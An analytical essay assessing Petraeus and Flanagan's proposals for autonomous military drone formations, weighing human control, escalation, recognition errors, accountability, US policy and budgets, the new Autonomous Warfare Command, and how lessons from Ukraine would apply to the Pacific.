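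The Phalanx gun, the navy's Aegis and the army's Patriot can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, notes in a paper critical of autonomous weapons. An operator can therefore clear them to engage a type of threat for a period of time, much as Petraeus and Flanagan's commander clears a corridor.

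But missile defence differs from a ground attack in surroundings, software and urgency. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse the sensors, but rejects them for close combat on the ground. ARI adds that Aegis and Patriot run on rules that engineers wrote and can trace after an accident, whereas modern recognition software learns its rules from data.

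Urgency matters most because Petraeus bases his argument on it. A vehicle travelling at 64 kilometres an hour, the top speed that Ukraine's ZIR guidance kit can handle, takes 28 seconds to cover 500 metres, which is long enough for a person with a working video link to approve or reject a strike. The case for striking ground targets without human approval therefore depends on broken links, or on having too few people to approve hundreds of strikes at once. Both are serious problems, but missile defence is not a precedent for either.

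The comparison works much better for drones that attack other drones. Petraeus told MacAlpine that he expects "massive quantities of drones fighting massive quantities of drones", and an interceptor that picks the wrong drone has usually destroyed only a machine. Even Deveraux (2026), whose US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework* favours using autonomous weapons, puts missile defence in a separate category. Deveraux also finds precedents elsewhere, including in mines, which kill without anyone's approval at the time. Mines are more like a disconnected drone, but they are not a reassuring precedent.

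### Speed, politics and escalation

Petraeus and Flanagan can reconcile fast machines with human control of politics only if political decisions can be made separately from the decisions machines make in combat. The commander judges in advance that destroying armour in a given corridor serves the war's purpose, and the machines then destroy it at machine speed. This is plausible on a front line that most civilians have left.

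It is much less plausible in the wars Petraeus fought. Whether a strike will make more enemies than it kills often depends on who is in the house that day, and a commander who never sees the strike beforehand can judge this only for strikes in general. Yet he and Flanagan expect formations to transform irregular warfare too, naming the Sahel and Gaza, partly by "collapsing the time" between identifying a target and striking it. In a counterinsurgency, that may be when someone asks whether to strike at all. Their scheme allows a commander to demand confirmation for every strike in such a war, and their account of political effect suggests that a good commander would. The machines would then be useful mainly for surveillance and for guarding troops, uses that Petraeus and Flanagan also mention.

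They warn that if one side's systems attack at machine speed, the other side's autonomous defences may answer in kind, and within minutes both could be in an escalated exchange "that no human commander intended or authorized". To prevent this, they would set limits in advance and keep commanders in control of decisions to escalate. Limits on area and time, and rules for aborting, would help to contain the damage. But each commander writes rules without knowing the enemy's, and systems following two cautious sets of rules could still trigger attacks from each other. A person could break the cycle by pausing their own side's systems if the communications link worked and they believed the enemy would pause too, but a commander who has learned that waiting loses wars has little reason to believe that.

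Petraeus may well be right that a force that waits for human decisions would do badly against autonomous formations, but nobody has tested this forecast yet. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a typical strike by one small FPV drone in Ukraine involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. Both armies mostly fight this way, so the war cannot yet show whether he is right.

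### Recognition, supervision and blame

Every part of the scheme relies on software to recognise what its sensors pick up. ARI argues that this software is least dependable in unfamiliar conditions. A model trained on overhead images of Houston, for example, would perform poorly on images of Russia or Germany. It would also give wrong answers with high confidence, so neither the operator nor the software could be relied on to notice the errors. The commander's last instruction, a default for unforeseen conditions, does nothing if the machine cannot detect those conditions. An enemy can also cause this failure deliberately by feeding the system misleading data.

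Ramos makes a stronger claim, that AI "structurally cannot replace" human judgment in close combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context to tell which. Ramos draws on leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, the platoon's radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, but it hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. This is an odd story to rest the claim on, because it shows human judgment failing even when all its sources agreed. Ramos allows that AI that flagged contradictions between the sensors might have changed the outcome. "Structurally" is also a strong word for the limits of a technology improving this fast.

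A more practical limit is how much computing power a drone can carry. The most capable AI models will probably have to run outside the drone, over a link that the enemy can jam, according to GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*. Smaller models can run on board but do less. So for some time, drones are likely to depend on weaker software when they lose contact, which is when they most need good judgment.

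Keeping a person involved does not solve everything either, because people tend to accept what a machine recommends, a habit known as automation bias. ARI thinks that under time pressure a human on the loop ends up approving recommendations without really checking them. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks. ARI wants Congress to guarantee humans at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defensive systems. Five seconds is better than none, but it is hard to believe that anyone could check a school's location in that time. The critics' evidence partly supports Petraeus, because if live approval is often a formality, limits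 that a staff worked out carefully over several days might protect civilians better.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) raises two legal objections. One is that the machines would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, as the law of war requires, because they miss subtle signs of intention. This matters less for a tank, which is plainly military, than for a man on foot, who may be a soldier, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. Human operators were presumably watching the Russians who, by Zelensky's account, surrendered to unmanned systems in April 2026. A drone without a link to an operator would have to recognise the surrender by itself.

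The other objection is that opaque software makes it hard to hold any individual responsible. Deveraux has the best reply. People design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, so Deveraux locates human judgment in those decisions and not in the last seconds before impact. The air force officer Joseph Chapa says that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". Deveraux would have the military certify the people who plan these missions, treat a commander's launch order like the release of any other destructive weapon, write restrictions for each operation, and investigate and record every unintended attack. Petraeus and Flanagan propose a very similar scheme but say less about what happens after a mistake.

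Deveraux's reply works well for responsibility, because after a bad strike a commander can be identified who ordered the launch. Ramos likewise told a superior at once that the error in 2009 was "my decision and my responsibility". The reply is less convincing about control. Deveraux writes that humans are "always in control" of these weapons because they build and task them, but by that definition they would control even a drone that had just done something nobody expected. If nobody could have expected it, a court might reasonably hesitate to convict the commander.

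Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that once AI takes people out of the decision to kill, "it's easier for you to go to war". Rules for commanders cannot address this concern because they apply only after a government has decided to fight.

### American rules and the talks in Geneva

American policy already allows most of what Petraeus proposes. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each strike. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), the Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, complains that officials keep citing such a requirement although it does not exist. In June 2026 a defence official still told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has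 always been in the loop". That statement is defensible only if "the loop" is defined as broadly as Chapa defines it.

The directive has strict rules for developing these weapons, including approval by several undersecretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Deveraux finds little guidance on how commanders should use them afterwards. Petraeus and Flanagan's list of limits would fill part of that gap. They differ from the directive's original 2012 version mainly on lost communications links. That version, as quoted by FAS (the Federation of American Scientists), lists "communications degradation" among the failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Petraeus and Flanagan treat it as a normal condition of battle that commanders must plan to fight through.

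Policy has moved towards faster adoption during 2026. In a January memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force, and the Pentagon began requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive containing the human-judgment requirement was still in force in June, so Human Rights Watch's statement that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement seems wrong, or at least premature.

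On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public. The memorandum also commits the government to AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Operators can do neither while a formation's links are down, so it doesn't meet the definition until they return. The new directive will have to address this, perhaps by counting limits set before launch as a form of control.

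The Senate Armed Services Committee faced the same difficulty in the draft defence bill it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. It would also forbid the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch. Yet the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The rules were still unsettled on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong ones in the bill. If the Senate's version becomes law, an important question will be whether an abort rule written before launch counts as a way to stop the weapon.

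International rules are further off. Governments have debated autonomous weapons for about a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in January 2026 Deveraux found no consensus even on what people must do before activating one. When talks resumed in Geneva that March, delegates had a draft treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, and Human Rights Watch urged them to strengthen it. Petraeus and Flanagan take no position on a treaty in their essay, but neither side could reliably prevent the runaway exchange they fear just by improving the rules for its own machines.

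## How Petraeus wants Western armed forces to change

Petraeus wants Western armed forces to work out how they would fight with autonomous systems before they buy them in bulk. He and Flanagan propose starting with a concept of how formations of machines would win a battle. Officers would then write the concept into doctrine, reorganise units to suit it, teach leaders to command software, and train the units, including for when communications fail. The forces would buy at scale only after these steps, and would keep revising the concept as they learned from experiments.

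### Why concepts come first

They argue that each step depends on the one before. Until someone has decided what an autonomous formation is for, a staff college can't teach officers to command it, and a procurement office can't know whether it needs many simple drones or fewer that share targets. They warn that a military that skips the early steps will end up with "autonomous trinkets instead of autonomous warfare".

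But neither army in Ukraine followed this order. Petraeus and Flanagan write that Russia is "iterating faster than any Western institution" without a coherent doctrine. Ukrainian crews learned much of what they know by using the drones they had. Petraeus and Flanagan answer that a war that escalates quickly would leave the United States no time to learn while fighting. That's fair, but officers in peacetime still need to use drones to find out what works. The order makes more sense as a warning against mass purchases than as a reason to delay all purchases.

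Petraeus and Flanagan also want to speed up the early steps. The Pentagon needs at least 15 months to revise core doctrine and NATO needs 15 to 20, while Ukrainian engineers update software in weeks or less. They would let theatre commanders, who run operations in one region, publish interim guidance for their units to test and correct. They would post concept writers alongside operational units, as Ukraine does with its drone innovation teams, so that lessons no longer arrive months late through headquarters. Staff and war colleges would add autonomous operations to their existing war games instead of designing new programmes. These changes are cheap, and their main risk is that two theatre commanders publish conflicting guidance, which joint doctrine exists to prevent.

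### Drone battalions and a drone service

Petraeus and Flanagan want dedicated units designed from the start around people working with machines, because adding drones to a unit built around crewed vehicles leaves the old design in place. In the House of Lords, Petraeus asked military leaders to rethink force structures that "have served successfully for generations", UK Defence Journal reported. He also thinks armoured manoeuvre has effectively stopped in Ukraine, which suggests that drone battalions should replace some armoured ones, but the essay does not name any units to cut.

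Western armies have decent reasons to keep their tanks. Infantry had to take the ground at Lyptsi, and soldiers crossing open ground need protection that a drone battalion doesn't provide. An army whose planes could reach the front might also destroy enough drone crews and depots for armour to move again, but neither side's planes can reach it in Ukraine, so the war hasn't tested this. Petraeus argued in October 2026 that drones had made traditional manoeuvre warfare obsolete, according to NDTV's *We Don't Have 5 Years* (2026). "Obsolete" seems too strong, since he had told the Lords on 1 September that tanks still operate, though only under extraordinary threat.

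Congress also still backs armour. The Congressional Research Service lists a Pentagon request of $1.13 billion for upgrades to Abrams tanks in the 2027 fiscal year, and the committees that had acted proposed almost the same amount. They disagreed about the XM30, a planned infantry fighting vehicle. House appropriators would cut its funding from $840 million to $320 million because the money was "early to need", meaning requested before it was needed. The Senate Armed Services Committee would instead add a little to develop uncrewed ground vehicles. The Senate committee's approach would keep armoured units and give them robots, which is close to what Petraeus and Flanagan warn against.

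Petraeus and Flanagan also complained in March 2026 that the United States had not set up an unmanned systems force, whereas Ukraine had made its own a separate branch in 2024. The case for a separate service is mostly about careers and money. "The military promotes what it values", they write, and they want it to promote officers who can turn a commander's purpose into instructions for software, and who treat software engineers, data scientists and electronic warfare specialists as essential staff. In a drone service, officers with those skills would be doing the main job instead of competing for promotion with tank commanders in a tank brigade.

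But they credit Ukraine's speed partly to engineers who work beside combat units. A separate service could pull specialists away from the infantry who need them. Dedicated drone units inside the existing services would avoid this, but their officers would depend on those services' promotion boards.

### Replicator and the Predator

Petraeus and Flanagan's main example of buying systems without a concept for using them is Replicator, a programme the Pentagon announced in 2023 to counter China with large numbers of cheap, expendable drones. The Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025 and delivered hundreds. Petraeus and Flanagan add that the programme focused on hardware and neglected how the machines would fight together.

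Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) attributes the shortfall to other causes. The chosen drones had persistent technical faults, worked badly with existing command systems, and cost too much and took too long to build. Some candidates were unfinished or existed only as ideas. The programme never obtained software that could direct large mixed swarms. It also had no budget line of its own, so officials kept having to move money from elsewhere.

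The missing software comes closest to supporting Petraeus and Flanagan, because programmers can't write code to direct a swarm until someone decides how it should fight. But better doctrine would not have repaired faulty drones or made drones cheaper. Replicator is therefore fairly weak evidence that doctrine was the obstacle, though it is good evidence that the Pentagon struggles to buy drones.

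The Predator is a better example, because the United States had bought drones that worked but couldn't use them fully without enough trained people and the organisation to support them. In *The Pentagon could be about to make a $55 billion mistake* (2026), an opinion article for The Hill, Petraeus and Flanagan recall that each continuous Predator patrol needed nearly 150 people, including pilots, sensor operators, mechanics, image analysts and linguists. Bob Gates, the defence secretary at the time, remarked that the biggest challenge with unmanned systems was manning them. Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026) gives the 150 figure for each aircraft, but it covers a round-the-clock patrol, which several aircraft fly in turn.

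Autonomy should reduce the number of pilots, but armed forces will still need mechanics, planners and analysts, as well as people to program and test the formations.

### The $54.6 billion request

The Hill article responded to the Trump administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon office that absorbed Replicator in late 2025. That was about 240 times DAWG's 2026 allocation of $225.9 million. Petraeus and Flanagan applauded the size of the request but objected to how the Pentagon would spend the money. By their count, less than 2 percent, or under $1.1 billion, would go to doctrine and integration. They asked Congress to reserve at least 5 percent, about $2.7 billion, for doctrine, training and force design. They also wanted contracts to provide for continuous feedback from users, and they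 wanted regular reports on how quickly lessons from operations reach doctrine, training and procurement.

The 2 percent covers doctrine and integration, while the 5 percent covers doctrine, force design and training, which is expensive. Defense One reports that DAWG already plans to emphasise training in its first years, alongside procurement, operations and maintenance. Depending on how much of that training counts, the real gap could be smaller than $1.6 billion. It would also shrink if "integration" included the software that coordinates different drones, which is one of DAWG's main projects.

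Budget documents support the large totals better than the 2 percent figure. The Pentagon's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion under next-generation technology and autonomy, a category that covers more than DAWG. Inside Government Contracts counts about $74 billion for all drone and counter-drone lines. The 2 percent figure comes from Petraeus and Flanagan and is best treated as their estimate, though Autonomy Global's *$55 Billion for Autonomous Warfare* repeats it. The services also have their own schools and doctrine staffs, so DAWG's share doesn't measure all U.S. spending in these areas.

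A bigger problem is that Congress may not approve most of the money. Only $1 billion of the request is in the ordinary defence budget. The other $53 billion or so depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. If reconciliation fails, the proposed reserve would shrink to $50 million (5 percent of $1 billion), and the drone spending it was meant to balance would shrink too.

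In mid-2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that committees had drafted defence bills for 2027, but Congress had passed neither the authorisation act nor the appropriations act. The authorisation bill was still unfinished in late October. Some members supported using reconciliation for defence. House defence spending subcommittee chair Ken Calvert told air force officials to put priority needs "either in the base budget or in the supplemental". Reconciliation also makes a reserve harder to enforce. When Congress last used it for defence, it provided money for broad purposes without the usual line-by-line explanation, so lawmakers would probably have to write the 5 percent into the law itself.

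The request would partly address Petraeus and Flanagan's worry about sequence, because DAWG would have up to five years to commit the reconciliation money and could release it as the technology matures. It could spend the first year or two on concepts and trials if officials and suppliers were willing to leave tens of billions of dollars unspent during that time.

### The House of Lords lecture

Petraeus also made the argument in Britain on 1 September 2026, in a lecture to the Lords that RUSI published as *The Special Relationship in an Era of Strategic Transformation* (2026). He said that money is rarely the greatest obstacle to military change, and that people find it harder to question old assumptions. He described American innovation as the most dynamic in the world, but said the United States had "not yet developed the revolutionary new concept of warfare" it needed. He called the counterinsurgency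 reforms of 2006 "modest compared with what is required now". He also said that no country would gain a lasting advantage "simply by purchasing better technology", which The National (2026) interpreted as an allusion to the war with Iran, in which the United States had far better weapons but had not achieved a political result.

Petraeus urged Britain to become the first major Western country to organise its defence institutions around the kind of warfare Ukraine has pioneered, and to help lead NATO's transformation. He chose Britain because it had recognised the Russian threat early and supported Ukraine steadily, which he called "strategic clarity". He praised the government's Strategic Defence Review and Defence Investment Plan for their attention to autonomy, electronic warfare and faster procurement, but described them as a beginning. He said NATO's operational headquarters would also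 have to think and organise differently.

Recognising a threat early is a foreign policy judgment, so it is weak evidence that the British armed forces can rebuild themselves. Petraeus was also a guest speaking to British legislators, so some flattery was to be expected. A better argument might be that a smaller military is easier to reorganise. He acknowledged that Britain has serious economic and fiscal constraints. Money may matter more there than his general rule suggests, because Britain cannot easily pay for a new force while keeping the old one.

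Petraeus said NATO needs a common understanding of the new warfare before its members can reorganise effectively, yet he wants Britain to reorganise first. These positions are consistent only if Britain drafts the concept and tests it for its allies, accepting that they may later choose something different.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" over the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that the Pentagon aims to establish it by 1 October 2027, after Congress passes the necessary legislation. Until then, an interim team, Project Agincourt, will link operators with companies and move decisions and money closer to front-line units. Each military department is also phasing in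 new job categories for autonomous warfare.

*Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes the planned command as the military's twelfth combatant command, the highest kind of joint headquarters. In April, Hegseth had promised only a sub-unified command, which would have answered to an existing combatant command. Each service will add its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

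In March, Petraeus and Flanagan had complained that no major command was responsible for developing joint doctrine for autonomous formations. The new command is an obvious place to do that work, but Vincent's account of the announcement does not list writing doctrine among its tasks, and the doctrine still does not exist. The command would partly address their complaint about the lack of an unmanned systems force, since it would offer careers and some of the powers of a service while the services also build their own components. Project Agincourt directly addresses their request for faster feedback between users and manufacturers, at least on paper. Congress still has to decide on the 5 percent.

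Hegseth's reading of the war is close to theirs. He said Ukraine showed the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", not that one type of drone wins wars. Petraeus praised the command in October but still called for "urgent revolutionary institutional change", according to *US military needs 'urgent revolutionary institutional change' to prepare for modern war* (Livingstone, 2026).

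Their remaining difference is mostly about speed. In New Delhi on 23 October, Petraeus said militaries could not take five years to redesign themselves "because we don't have five years", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Warns Militaries Cannot Wait Five Years to Adapt to Drone Warfare* (2026). NDTV reports that he thinks armies risk being left behind if they do not overhaul themselves within a year. The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to open almost exactly a year after that speech, and opening a headquarters is far less than overhauling an army.

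### China and the distances of the Pacific

Petraeus and Flanagan cite China as a reason to hurry. They write that it is investing heavily in "intelligentized warfare", China's term for building AI into command, targeting and the coordination of forces. The People's Liberation Army has also published doctrine on attacking an opponent's AI by corrupting its data, disrupting its algorithms and using electronic warfare. China has therefore started with ideas, as Petraeus and Flanagan say a military should. But published doctrine is evidence only of what Chinese officers intend, and their forces have not fought a major war since 1979.

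China's doctrine on attacking AI is also a reason for caution, though Petraeus and Flanagan don't develop this point. A formation fighting without a communications link depends entirely on its software and data. If China corrupted either, nobody could correct the machines until the link came back. A force that adopted autonomy quickly but protected it badly would be vulnerable to the attacks China's doctrine describes.

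In the South China Sea, they expect autonomy to help against "gray-zone" pressure, meaning coercion that stops short of war. Machines could watch large areas around the clock and flag unusual movements, which now takes shifts of analysts watching video feeds. This is among the safest uses they propose, because the software would direct people's attention rather than choose targets.

The essay does not mention Taiwan, so any plan for deterring an invasion there with unmanned systems has to be inferred. Its best precedent is Ukraine's unmanned boats, which sank Russian warships and on one occasion shot down fighter jets. An invasion fleet would consist of large, slow targets crossing open water. If Taiwan had thousands of such boats and drones hidden along its coast, China would have to expect heavy losses before landing any soldiers, which might deter it.

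How well the rest of the Ukrainian experience would apply to Taiwan depends on where the drones are launched, because much of the advantage of large numbers of cheap drones disappears with distance. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, roughly four times the 32-kilometre danger zone Petraeus describes in Ukraine. Small FPV drones could attack landing craft near the beaches but could not cross the strait. American forces on Guam would be some 2,700 kilometres away. To cover that distance, a drone must either be large and expensive or be carried most of the way by a ship or aircraft, which China would try to sink or shoot down.

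The case for autonomy gets stronger over the Pacific, though. According to CSIS, distance and the curvature of the Earth can cut a drone's link to its operator, as can jamming. A drone on a long flight over the Pacific might therefore lose contact without any enemy interference. A warship on open water should also be easier for software to recognize than a man beside a farmhouse, provided the software can tell warships from merchant ships.

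The comparison with Ukraine is weakest on supply. Petraeus and Flanagan attribute Ukraine's rapid adaptation partly to short supply chains, which Taiwan would not have under a blockade. Engineers abroad could still send new software while communications lasted, but delivering new hardware every few weeks would be impossible, so most of the drones would have to be on the island before the war began. This is a problem for a programme that puts buying at scale last, because even a good concept for using drones would not deter an attack without the stockpile.

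Petraeus would probably reply that each region needs its own concept. In New Delhi he advised India to develop one for a two-front challenge from China and Pakistan, and said that lessons from Ukraine should be adapted to each theatre, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Calls for New Warfare Concept for India Amid China-Pakistan Two-Front Threat* (2026). This is sensible, but it means that a concept for the Pacific still has to be developed, and that lessons from Ukraine can provide only part of it.

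Haste makes it easier to adopt the wrong parts. Petraeus and Flanagan expect that a technique that works on Monday may soon be obsolete by Friday. If so, a doctrine based on this year's fighting could be out of date before units have learned it. Their interim guidance and regular reports would help catch such mistakes. A commander can withdraw bad guidance in a day, but rebuilding a disbanded tank battalion takes years. An army could therefore rewrite its guidance at once and convert a few battalions as a trial, keeping the rest of its armour until exercises in the region where it expects to fight showed that drones could do the job.
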